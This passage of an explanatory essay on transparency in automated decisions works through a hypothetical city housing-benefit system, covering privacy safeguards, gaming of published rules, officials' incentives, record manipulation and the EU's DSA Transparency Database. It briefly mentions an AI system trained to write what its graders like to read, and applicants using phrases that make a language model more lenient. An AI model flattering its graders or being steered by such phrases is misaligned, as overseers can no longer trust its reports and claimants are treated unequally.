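| Redaction | Private facts disappear from the record | The fact that exposes the mistake may disappear too |
| Coarser categories | More people fit each description | Patterns inside a category disappear |
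| Delay | Some secrets expire, and batches can hide exact dates | Mistakes continue in the meantime |
| Consent | People decide whether strangers may read about them | The public records no longer represent all decisions |
| Access on conditions | Fewer people see sensitive material | Fewer people can notice a fault |
| Statistics with added noise | No individual record is public | Nobody can check a reason, and small groups are lost in the noise |

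How much a safeguard limits what readers can check depends on how the city applies it. If the city replaces the claimant's wages with the band 1,500 to 2,000 euros, and her son's with 500 to 1,000, the total could be anything from 2,000 to 3,000, so readers can't tell whether it exceeds the limit of 2,600. It would be better to publish no wages and write "above the limit with the second adult's income, below it without". Readers then can't check the addition, but they can still see that the refusal depends on the second adult's income.

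The choice of categories to merge matters more than the number merged. Reducing 25 grounds to five would hide the 300 faulty refusals among all the other refusals about income. If the city kept the 25 grounds and four age bands but merged its 40 districts into five areas, there would be 500 combinations, and if records were spread evenly across them, only about one record in 3,000 would be unique. The journalist could still see the detailed reasons, but not the individual districts. The city could publish approval rates by district separately, as long as nobody could link them to individual records.

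Exact dates can help identify people. With 250 working days and 40 districts, about 67% of refusals would be the only one from their district that day. Publishing in batches without dates removes this clue, but it also delays the discovery of errors. If the fault in the register causes 300 wrong refusals a year, a three-month delay means about 75 households receive one before any outsider can read the first. More than half of them will already have missed the six-week deadline for objecting. Delay also does little to protect facts such as an illness, which people may want to keep private for life.

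Asking the claimant for consent doesn't protect her son, because she can't consent on his behalf. She may also hesitate to say no to an office she depends on. If a random tenth of households agreed to publication, 30 of the 300 faulty refusals would be public, which is enough to notice the problem. But people with a court order or a serious illness would probably withhold consent most often, so the public would know least about how the city treats them.

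Conditional access lets the records keep more detail, but a legal right to apply for access does not guarantee that applicants will get it. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026) note that the Digital Services Act's provisions on access for researchers have met substantial barriers in practice.

Publishing only statistics looks safest, but even totals can leak. Shokri and colleagues mention a successful 2008 attack that detected whether particular people were in aggregated genetic data. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible published results, it requires that

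P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, because the published figures then depend very little on whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 3 when ε is 0.5. Developers can apply the same idea while training a model, and *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) investigates this as a defence against membership inference.

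Noise of that size would not hide the difference between 160 of 200 landlords' letters accepted in the north and 120 of 200 in the south. But if only five applicants needed an interpreter and the city wrongly refused four of them, nobody could see that in the noisy figures. The city also can't keep publishing new tables about the same people, because each one either weakens their protection or needs more noise.

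### When nobody can match the record to the case

The EU's Transparency Database relies on anonymity and, as Brandes points out, must exclude personal data. Trujillo and colleagues add that its entries contain only metadata about each moderation decision, and that readers cannot directly link them to a particular post or user.

Suppose a newspaper's post quotes a slur to condemn it, and a platform removes the post as hate speech because it contains the slur. The public entry lists the rule, the date, and whether software made the decision. The newspaper can see the mistake because it has the post, but to everyone else the entry looks like a correct removal.

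Outsiders can still compare what platforms report in different places. Trujillo and colleagues checked entries from eight large platforms against the platforms' own transparency reports and found that some had submitted contrasting information. These discrepancies are a good reason to distrust the figures, but they can't show whether a particular removal was justified.

This conflict is hard to avoid, because a reader checks a reason by comparing it with the facts, and anonymity hides who the facts are about. The journalist can find 300 refusals in which the form and the register disagree, but if the records are truly anonymous, she can't ring the households and ask who lives there.

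The city could reduce the conflict by replacing the claim number on each public record with a random code that only the claimant receives. The claimant could then find her record, check that it matches her letter, and show it to the journalist if she wished. An ombudsman who held the list of codes could forward the journalist's questions to all 300 households, which could decide whether to reply. This would let the journalist investigate the pattern without the city giving her anyone's name, though she would hear only from the households that replied and would have to trust the ombudsman to forward her questions.

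### Other people's data in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

A case from Vienna shows that even checking a decision about oneself can require other people's data. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed that her credit was very good. When she sought a proper explanation, Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the remaining information was protected as a trade secret.

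The Viennese court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: her own data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check the accuracy of this information, she would also need a list of other people's scores from the same calculation, covering the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gave CK the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which the city's reruns show.

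The Court held that an operator that thinks an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in access and secrecy and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected that rule because these interests must be weighed case by case, and a country can't fix the result in advance.

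The city therefore can't withhold the whole explanation from the claimant just because it mentions her son's wages. It might tell her that a second adult's income took the household over the limit, without giving the amount. If she suspected the amount was wrong, she could ask the authority to let her see it.

The judgment helps informal monitoring much less, because it concerns people's access to explanations of decisions about themselves and gives the journalist no right to read anything. The case also shows how slow individual weighing can be. An Austrian court had found in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice answered, and the Austrian authorities or courts still had to do the weighing.

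A city with 4,000 refusals a year can't send each one to a court, so it needs standard rules about what to show. These rules are probably compatible with the judgment if a claimant can ask the authority to make an exception in her case.

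## Preventing gaming by applicants and by operators

Anyone who reads the claimant's record can see that a lease for the second adult can turn a refusal into an approval. A mother whose son moved out in March can send his new lease, and the city will correct its mistake. Another family may read the same record and decide that their son should move out, because his wages disqualify them and the household will qualify once he has gone. A third family, whose son still lives at home, may borrow a lease from one of his friends and submit it as his.

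Only the family with the borrowed lease is gaming the system, because only that family gets an approval it doesn't deserve. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish such cases by how the decision changes. Gaming turns a correct refusal into a wrong approval. Sending the genuine lease turns a wrong refusal into a correct approval, and the son's real move turns a correct refusal into a correct approval. The council may regret a policy that pushes grown-up children out of their homes, but that is a fault in the policy, not cheating by the families.

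The distinction between gaming a published rule and legitimately meeting it depends on who deserves the benefit, which the system's output can't establish. If the benefit office could call every successful response to a published rule gaming, it could accuse even a claimant who submitted a genuine lease.

### Faking a score

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016. The operator publishes a rule. Applicants who would fail it alter their data if approval is worth more to them than the money and effort it takes. The operator expects this, so it looks for the rule that produces the fewest errors after applicants have adjusted.

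Suppose the city scores each claim under its "particular hardship" exception for need, and grants every claim that scores 60 or more. A grant is worth 1 to the claimant, and each point she fakes means a loss of 0.1 in money, time and risk. Faking ten points means a loss of 1, so anyone whose true score is at least 50 can reach 60 without losing more than the grant is worth. The city then pays claimants with true scores between 50 and 59, whom it meant to refuse.

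The city could raise the bar to 70. A claimant who truly scores 60 would break even by faking the extra 10 points, while one who truly scores 59 would have to spend 1.1 times the value of the grant to get it. The city would again approve the people it wanted to approve, but only if everyone is equally able and willing to fake. It would refuse every honest claimant who scores between 60 and 69. Someone who truly scores 65 would have to lie, and spend half the value of the grant doing so, to get what she was entitled to.

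Some claimants can also fake more easily than others. Suppose a claimant whose brother is a lawyer can add up to 20 points to her score, while one who works nights and reads the form in her second language can add only 5. With the bar at 70, the first needs a true score of 50 and the second needs 65. The city would then pay the first with a true score of 52 and refuse the second with 63.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this harm as the "social burden" on a group, which is the average cost that its deserving members must pay to be accepted:

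burden on group g = E[lowest cost of reaching approval | deserving, member of g]

If deserving claimants have true scores spread evenly from 60 to 100, they must fake an average of 1.25 points to meet the bar at 70. The average burden is 0.06 for people like the lawyer's sister and 0.25 for people like the night worker. According to the paper, the gap between two groups grows whenever the operator improves its own results, whether one group finds it harder to adapt or its equally qualified members start with lower scores.

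Approving the same share of each group doesn't necessarily help. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) points out that the burden on a group depends on how far its refused members fall below the bar. If the city approves half the claims from the north and half from the south, but refused northerners score about 55 and refused southerners about 35, the southerners need five times as many points to reach 60. The paper shows that a separate bar for each group can reduce the disadvantaged group's burden, but a city that openly set different bars for different residents would probably be taken to court. It would be simpler to make honest claims easier to prove, by accepting several kinds of document and phoning the landlord directly, which would help the night worker a good deal but hardly help the forger.

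### Does hiding the rule help?

The city could instead leave the bar at 60 and tell nobody. This would work perfectly if claimants knew nothing about the system and didn't change their behaviour, but people compare results with friends and read advice online. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA.

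They therefore study an operator that prepares for gaming and hides its rule, while applicants work out an approximate version from other people's results. The "price of opacity" is the operator's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

In the city's case, suppose the secret bar is 70 and claimants believe it is 68. Those who truly score between 60 and 67 fake a score of 68, and those at 68 or 69 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The city refuses all of them, so everyone with a true score from 60 to 69 loses the grant because of a two-point mistake. If claimants believe the bar is 72, the damage is smaller. Those at 60 and 61 give up because faking a 72 seems not worth it, and most of the others fake more than they needed to.

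Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes in this way would have been approved under an open rule. They also show that secrecy must lower accuracy when the share of applicants whose results change is more than twice the open rule's error rate. Suppose the open rule gets 5% of cases wrong and secrecy changes the result for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be errors that secrecy corrects, so at least 7 are new errors, and the total error rate rises by at least 2 points. When the share is no more than twice the error rate, secrecy may raise or lower accuracy, and the paper includes examples in which it raises accuracy.

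The researchers then simulated gaming on 20,222 real loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Simulated applicants could alter six details, such as how much of their credit card limit they used. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The reduction was still about four points when each had seen 4,096 results.

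Applicants with few contacts did worst. When applicants had seen very few results, the lender wrongly refused about half of the deserving ones it would have approved under an open rule. One simulated borrower would have got her loan if she had told the truth, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too.

The study used real loan requests but simulated the applicants' behaviour, so its percentages can't be applied to housing benefit. The lender also used a rule designed for applicants who know it. Ghalme and colleagues show that an operator could learn a good secret rule if it knew exactly what applicants believed, though they consider this less realistic. Their result is mainly a warning to a city that raises its threshold because of gaming and then keeps the new threshold secret.

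*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented applicants and sees two features of each. One feature, such as education, makes people more productive. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows what it is can fake it easily. While the algorithm is secret, applicants don't know what the second feature is and can't fake it, so talented people can rely on it to set them apart and have less reason to study.

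Publishing the algorithm makes the second feature useless, because everyone fakes it. Talented applicants then have to get more education to stand out. If education is much easier for them than for the others, the firm can tell the two groups apart again. If it is only slightly easier, both groups study more, and the firm may gain because the people it hires are more productive. Publishing the algorithm can therefore make the firm's predictions more accurate, even though the firm can no longer use the second feature.

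Wang and colleagues find that applicants would prefer secrecy in most of the cases where the firm prefers openness, though both sides sometimes gain from openness. Their model also fits welfare benefits poorly, because a firm gains when applicants study, but a city gains nothing when a poor household spends three weekends collecting extra proof of its poverty. If openness makes an easily gamed signal useless, the benefit office should look for better evidence itself rather than leave claimants to compete by submitting more documents.

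### When publication really enables gaming

Models like these show that gaming is possible, but the council has to decide about particular pieces of information. Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing something can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The system uses an imperfect stand-in for what it ought to measure, so people can satisfy the stand-in without deserving the result.
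2. The published information concerns something that applicants can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

Their example is a charity that wants employees devoted to community service. If it hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can safely publish that rule, since hardly anyone without that devotion would put in the hours. If it requires only ten hours in total, applicants can easily game the rule, but the rule would be bad even without gaming, because people volunteer that briefly for all sorts of reasons.

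Accurate rules are usually hard to game. The exceptions are rules that rely on a connection people can break at will. If only members of a gang use a certain hideout, the police can identify members by watching the door, until the gang learns of the surveillance and moves. At the other extreme, a system that makes errors in every direction has little accuracy to lose, and an applicant who games it may well be correcting a wrong refusal. Cofone and Strandburg take concerns about gaming most seriously for moderately accurate systems.

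In the housing-benefit system, the test gives different answers for different details.

| Detail | Could publishing it enable gaming? | What the city should do |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit of 2,600 euros | Hardly, if employers supply the wage data. Someone who works fewer hours really does earn less | Publish it |
| Approval rates and error profile | No, because a claimant can't change them | Publish them |
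| Reliance on the population register | Yes, a family can remove a son who still lives at home | Publish it, and check whether he has registered elsewhere |
| Acceptance of a lease as proof of a move | Yes, all four conditions hold | Publish it, and verify leases |
| Phrases that make the language model more lenient | Yes, and copying a phrase is free | Remove the weakness, then publish the finding |
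| The claims that inspectors will visit next month | Yes, forgers would know when to be careful | Publish the list after the visits |

The lease is the hardest case because honest claimants need to know about it as much as forgers do. Suppose the benefit is worth 3,600 euros a year, the city checks one lease in twenty, and a forger who is caught gets no benefit. The fine would have to be 68,400 euros (0.95 × 3,600 ÷ 0.05) for forgery to stop paying on average. No council would demand that from a household of this kind, and few households could pay it.

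The city can check every lease that changes a decision, though. Most leases in the files don't affect the decision. If 600 a year do and each takes 20 minutes to verify with the landlord, checking them takes 200 hours a year. Verification addresses the first condition, since a verified lease is better evidence of a real move, and honest claimants still know what to send.

Publishing a rule also lets the city see how people try to get around it. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers, who used online groups to work out how to game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to close them.

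### Gaming as an excuse

Operators have reasons to exaggerate the danger of gaming. Publication can bring them lawsuits, bad press and less freedom, while most of its benefits go to other people. A benefit office also has to pay for each approval, so it may not welcome claimants who use a published rule to correct a wrong refusal. Cofone and Strandburg expect such offices to oppose disclosure more strongly than the risk of gaming justifies.

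New York City's school admissions process assigns pupils using priority rules and random numbers. School officials defended keeping the process secret partly by saying that parents would game it. Parents could conceivably exploit some priority rules, for instance by giving a false address, but they can't change a random number, so the argument for keeping the random numbers secret fails on the second condition.

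The kinds of errors a system makes can help an outsider judge whether its operator really fears gaming or is using it as an excuse not to publish the system's reasons. If the system makes many wrong approvals and few wrong refusals, the operator has evidently tolerated wrong approvals so far, and a sudden objection that publication might cause a few more deserves suspicion. If it makes many wrong refusals and few wrong approvals, the operator has at least tried to prevent the kind of error that gaming causes, so the fear is more believable. But this is also when publication can correct the most mistakes.

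An overall error rate can conceal this. Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates for black and white defendants were similar, but black defendants suffered more from wrong predictions that they would reoffend, and white defendants benefited more from wrong predictions that they would not. Under their staged disclosure, an operator that can't justify such a pattern must reveal more about the design, even if some gaming follows.

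Suppose a careful re-investigation of a sample suggests that the city makes 400 wrong refusals and 160 wrong approvals a year. The office could truthfully report that it wrongly refuses only 2.5% of entitled households (400 of 16,240) and wrongly approves 4.3% of the others (160 of 3,760), which makes it look generous. A tenants' lawyer could truthfully reply that it makes 2.5 wrong refusals for every wrong approval. The city should publish the four underlying numbers so that neither side can choose only the figure that suits it.

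If publishing Instruction 12 helped 250 wrongly refused families prove that a son had left, and tempted 40 others to forge a lease that nobody caught, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 560 to 350. Cofone and Strandburg think that denying food stamps to a family in need almost certainly does society more harm than giving them to a family that could manage without. If the same is true of housing benefit, the case for publishing is stronger than it looks from the totals alone. The office could still object that the estimate of 40 is too low, but then it should have to explain where the extra forgers would come from.

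### Officials who write for an audience

Publication also changes the behaviour of the people who write instructions, review difficult claims and overrule the system. The economist Andrea Prat showed in a 2005 model that an agent who doesn't know his own ability may, when observed, do what people expect of an able agent.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of a certain type of hardship claim deserve refusal. Half the officials are able and always judge these claims correctly, the other half decide as if by coin toss, and no official knows which kind he is. An able official refuses 70% of the claims and a weak one 50%. An observer assumes that officials follow their own judgement and sees only an official's decision on one claim. If the official refused it, the observer should put the chance that he is able at 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. If he approved it, the chance is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 38%.

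An official reads a claim and thinks it should succeed. He has a 56% chance of being right, so the public would want him to approve it, but he will look more able if he refuses. The incentive changes if observers later learn which decisions were correct. Able officials in this example never make mistakes, so he then looks most able by choosing the answer more likely to be right.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) later tested the idea on real officials, the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts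 after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new ones. So members, who had thought their discussions were private, unexpectedly began speaking for the record that autumn.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". A more hopeful theory, which economists call the discipline effect, was that members would prepare better if outsiders could judge their work.

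Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after it. They used software that sorts words into topics to analyse two parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of interest rates they have to react to what the chairman has just proposed.

After the change, members spoke for longer and used more numbers, and in the discussion of interest rates they made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions. But the economy and the way staff edited the transcripts had also changed, so the researchers looked at whether newer members had changed more than experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank, had made a similar point about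 young colleagues with careers to build and families to support.

Both effects appeared. When discussing the economy, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to experienced members, which suggests they were better prepared. When discussing interest rates, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member influenced what other members later talked about. Newer members gained influence, especially over Greenspan's choice of topics. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. In a summary of an earlier version, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) judged that transparency had been positive overall, although it made the debate more sterile.

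That conclusion assumes that influence over topics is a sign of useful information. The study didn't test whether interest rates were better chosen, and central bankers in the 1990s worked in a very different setting from a benefit office. Still, publication seems to have improved the work that people prepared in advance and discouraged them from disagreeing aloud in the debate on interest rates. A decision record is prepared work, while an argument among three officials about whether Instruction 12 is fair is more like that debate. The city can therefore publish the instruction and its justification but leave the argument unrecorded.

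Officials who overrule the system are in the position of Prat's agent. If the system recommends refusing a claim and an official approves it, the public record will show that he overruled the system, but few people will ever know whether he was right. The city can reduce the pressure to follow the recommendation by publishing the decision under the name of the head of the office, as it already does in the claimant's record. It can also re-investigate a sample of overruled recommendations and publish how often the officials were right.

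The people who buy, configure and supervise the AI system have careers to protect. The system does not, but training can still teach it to write what its graders like to read.

### Records that flatter the office

An official who fears embarrassment may also change the record rather than the decision. Brandes describes a survey in which Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories, or falsified records. His summary gives no percentages, so it shows that these practices occur but not how often.

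Some gaming by operators is hard to detect from the published file because nothing in the file is false. Suppose the city starts publishing its refusals, and they fall from 4,000 to 3,400. Over the same year, claims listed as "withdrawn by the applicant" rise from 200 to 800. Someone may have phoned the extra 600 applicants, told them they would probably be refused, and suggested that they withdraw. That seems more likely than 600 more people changing their minds on their own.

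Brandes also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that if only the organisation under scrutiny writes a record, the record can't prove that nothing is missing. Software can show that nobody has altered a log's entries since the office wrote them, but not that the office entered everything. The countermeasures therefore need something that the benefit office doesn't control.

| Manipulation | Countermeasure |
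|---|---|
| Writing or changing reasons after a complaint | Send a copy to the claimant and to an outside archive at the moment of decision |
| Putting refusals in a harmless category | Publish totals for every outcome, and have the ombudsman ring a sample of people who "withdrew" |
| Leaving a decision out | Give each applicant a receipt code, and let her check that it appears in the public list |
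| Stating a false fact | Compare the record with the system's log and the claimant's own papers |
| Reducing only the errors that outsiders count | Let the ombudsman choose the sample and change the questions from year to year |

The last of these is a consequence of publishing the error profile. Wang and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Cofone and Strandburg likewise expect operators to work hardest on the errors people blame them for. If newspapers write about overpaid households and rarely about wrongly refused ones, the office can improve its reputation by demanding more proof from everybody, which will reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong refusals. An outside body can catch this only if it investigates both kinds of error, and it should choose the cases after the office has decided them, so that nobody can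 give the sampled files special care.

### Readers who game

People who read the records can also exploit them. A campaigner against housing benefit might quote the line in the claimant's record about two registered adults and omit the caveat that the decision doesn't establish that she lied. His readers would think she was a fraud. The city can't prevent this, but it can state the limits of a finding in the same paragraph as the finding, and give each public record a permanent address so anyone can look up the full record.

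A misleading choice of statistics is harder to spot. With 40 districts and 25 grounds for refusal, someone can compare 1,000 combinations with the city average. If he calls a result suspicious when chance would produce it one time in twenty, about 50 combinations will look suspicious even in a fair system. He can then publish the worst of them. Every number in his article will be correct, and he may believe he has found discrimination. The best check is to test the same combination on the next year's records, because a pattern that arose by luck will usually disappear. Editors can also ask him how many combinations he tried.

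Coordinated complaints can mislead an office that treats the number of complaints as evidence. Forty neighbours who want a family out of their building could all report that the son still lives at home, with no evidence beyond what the first one said. The office should look for a fact it can check, such as a date on which somebody saw him there, and keep paying the benefit until it has checked. It should not discard complaints just because they share the same wording. If a tenants' union gives a standard letter to the 300 families with the register problem, the office will receive 300 identical letters that are all correct. Sorting the complaints is a matter for the complaints procedure.

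A rival software company has more money than either group. Suppose it lost the contract for the benefit system and now pays a consultancy to publish a report on the system's worst decisions without saying who funded it. The report may still be accurate, so the city should not ignore it. The city should ask who funded the work and how the consultancy chose the cases, then rerun those cases and publish the results. When the contract comes up again, the city can test every bidder's system on the same set of claims, which none of them has seen before. The rival will then have to show that its own system makes fewer mistakes than the present one.

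An embarrassed benefit office will be tempted to describe all its critics as rivals or cranks, just as it may describe all applicants as potential cheats. If the city ever limits someone's access for abusing the records, the ombudsman should make that decision, and only for conduct such as fabricating quotations or trying to identify claimants, not for hostility to the office.

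## Coping with too many records to read

Many records will never be read, and this problem is worst in the EU's Transparency Database, which collects platforms' statements of reasons. The database is open to everyone and has run since September 2023, so it is a good test of whether outsiders can cope with very large numbers of published reasons.

### From a removed video to a public entry

Suppose a platform's software mistakes garden shears for a weapon and removes a woman's gardening video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the platform must file a copy of the statement of reasons it gave her, without personal data, in the database. A small platform can fill in a web form, while a large one can have its computers submit up to 100 statements at a time. The entry, which does not contain the video, becomes searchable the next day.

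In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 367 platforms had filed 3,804,771,378 statements in the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software had made 43% of the decisions without human involvement. Later that autumn, Brandes saw a total of more than 4.7 billion.

Nobody needs permission to search, but how much a person can find depends on her skills and her computer. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* recommends a dashboard of charts for people with little technical knowledge, though the dashboard can't show results by country or language. Someone who wants individual entries can use the website's search, which stops at 10,000 results and lets her download 1,000 of them, according to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM. Programmers can send queries directly, but each query is limited to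 1,000 rows from the last six months, according to the Commission's *Research API* page.

To see everything, a reader has to download the daily files. In October 2024 these filled 4.1 terabytes and were growing by 5 to 10 gigabytes a day, according to the European Commission's documentation of its *dsa-tdb* software. A "light" version is easier for a journalist with an ordinary laptop to download, but it leaves out the longest text fields, including the facts behind each decision and the explanation of why the content broke a rule.

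She also has to be quick. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), entries are searchable for 180 days and the daily files stay on the website for 540. The files for 9 June 2024, the last day of that year's European Parliament elections, were due to be removed on 1 December 2025. The dashboard keeps totals for five years, but she can't use them to settle an argument about individual entries.

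### What 1.58 billion entries showed about an election

Before those elections, the large platforms said they had taken special measures against disinformation and other threats to the vote. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion entries from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, covering March to October 2024. TikTok filed 646 million of the entries and LinkedIn 293,000.

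The researchers counted each platform's entries per day and measured how long each post had been online before the platform acted. They compared the 97 days before the vote, the 38 days between the vote and the Parliament's election of the Commission president, and the 105 days after that. On most platforms, the number of entries rose slightly faster in the middle period. There was also no sign that platforms had waited until September to deal with election posts.

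A short campaign against election fraud might not show up in a trend, so Tessa and colleagues also examined the eight sharpest peaks. They could connect only one to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation, most of them about 45 days old. The researchers could make this connection because LinkedIn had filed the comments under "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". TikTok's peak on 10 May came from a mass suspension of accounts, but the reasons TikTok gave were too general to show what the accounts had done.

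Their explanation of other sudden changes is less convincing. They note that the EU adopted sanctions against Belarus on one common date, 29 June, and that a worldwide computer failure happened on another, 19 July. But something newsworthy happens on almost any date, and the entries don't show that the moderated posts were related to either event.

The platforms may have acted even though no change was visible. Some measures, such as directing voters to official information, don't restrict posts, so they don't produce a statement of reasons. The platforms may also have removed election posts under broader categories, or had few to remove. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities. But the public had hoped to check the platforms' claims, and the 1.58 billion entries didn't show which explanation was true.

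### Do standard forms help?

The database's faults were already known. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) had analysed all 353 million entries that the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. Tessa and colleagues repeated parts of that analysis on the last 100 days of their own study period and found little improvement. The average share of entries in the vague category "scope of platform service" had fallen only from 42.7% to 41.0%. Four platforms, including TikTok and Facebook, had never filled in the optional fields.

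X still claimed that humans had made nearly all its decisions, and had made them on the day the content appeared. This is hard to believe, since most of the content was synthetic media, such as deepfakes, which people can't easily find by hand in such numbers.

In July 2025, the Commission introduced standard templates for the transparency reports, in which platforms publish totals every six months, and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630.27 million entries that the eight platforms filed over the same months. They found that none of the platforms had followed all the instructions.

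Some faults were in the format. TikTok used country codes where the template asked for languages, and YouTube supplied a link to a PDF instead of its user numbers, although the templates were meant to let computers read the data.

Slow filing was a more serious problem for anyone hoping to notice a fault early. The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". LinkedIn filed almost immediately, but TikTok took a median of 17.6 days and X took 30.9. X filed nothing on 52 of the 184 days.

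Completeness also varied. Pinterest put every entry under the content type "other", usually with the label "Pin", which could be a picture or a video. The template required figures on the accuracy of automated moderation for each language. Pinterest gave only overall figures, and was the only platform that didn't break them down by language or country.

The researchers found the most striking faults when they compared the two sources. The following table shows how many times each platform reported acting on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, excluding advertisements on YouTube.

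| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
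| X | None | 20.87 million |

Some of the missing entries may be in the database under another heading. For example, Snapchat filed 1.76 million entries about actions that followed a notice of illegal content, but its report gives a total of only 2,961. Even if all the extra entries were mislabelled, they would explain less than a tenth of Snapchat's gap of 19 million.

Trujillo and colleagues warn that their comparison can't show which source is right or why the two differ. It also can't reveal an action that a platform left out of both. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found that the same source doesn't always give the higher count. In one reporting period, Instagram's report listed 18.0 million closed accounts and the database 12.6 million. In the next, the report listed 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. Instagram's categories differ between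 the two sources, which may partly explain this.

### What outsiders found and whether regulators acted

Outsiders have therefore learned a lot from the database, but mostly about the quality of the reporting. They found implausible claims by X, missing entries, vague categories and LinkedIn's late action against election misinformation. None of these studies identified a particular video or comment that a platform had wrongly removed, because the entries don't include the content. Similarly, if the journalist found that the city's annual report listed 4,000 refusals and its archive only 3,400, she would have a good story but still wouldn't know which families should have received the benefit.

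Some people have made the data easier to use. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the anonymous website DSA Lookup is a search engine for the bans that the chat platform Discord has to report under EU law. It covers bans since July 2024 and is updated daily.

There is less evidence that regulators have acted on what outsiders found. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Facebook and Instagram that dealt partly with threats to the 2024 elections, but Tessa and colleagues point out that the shortcomings at issue were not visible in the database. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, by mid-2025 the Commission had not disclosed any specific breach of the articles on statements of reasons and transparency reports in its investigations of several large platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and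 obstacles to researchers, not for its entries in the database.

The new templates are the clearest response to the researchers' complaints, but they left many of the old faults unfixed. On 2 December 2026, the Commission discussed the database and the reports with the largest platforms and national regulators, as it announced in *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The database had then been running for more than three years.

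### How many readers would it take?

The eight platforms' 630.27 million entries over 184 days come to about 3.4 million a day. A person who reads one a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so keeping up would take about 7,100 people with no days off. If 10,000 volunteers each read five entries a day, they would cover about 1.5% of the eight platforms' daily entries. Reading the entries of all 367 platforms would take about 44,000 full-time readers.

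A random sample needs far fewer people. If 1,500 randomly chosen entries show a certain fault in half the cases, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, and it is smaller for faults that are less common. Four people could read the sample in a day. The size of the archive hardly matters, so 1,500 entries are about as informative about 630 million as about six million.

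However, a sample of this size is almost useless for finding rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 entries, the chance that none of the 1,500 contains it is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,500, or 98.5%. Yet the fault would have affected about 6,300 decisions in half a year. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, one person would have to read about 300,000 entries, which would take two and a half years.

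A simple random sample will also usually contain the most records from whoever publishes the most. In *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about making the database easier to search, Maynard found that Google Shopping files the large majority of entries, nearly all about products it has stopped listing. Even a sample of 1,500 entries from just the eight social media platforms would probably include at most one from LinkedIn. It is better to draw a separate sample from each platform, just as the city should sample refusals separately from approvals.

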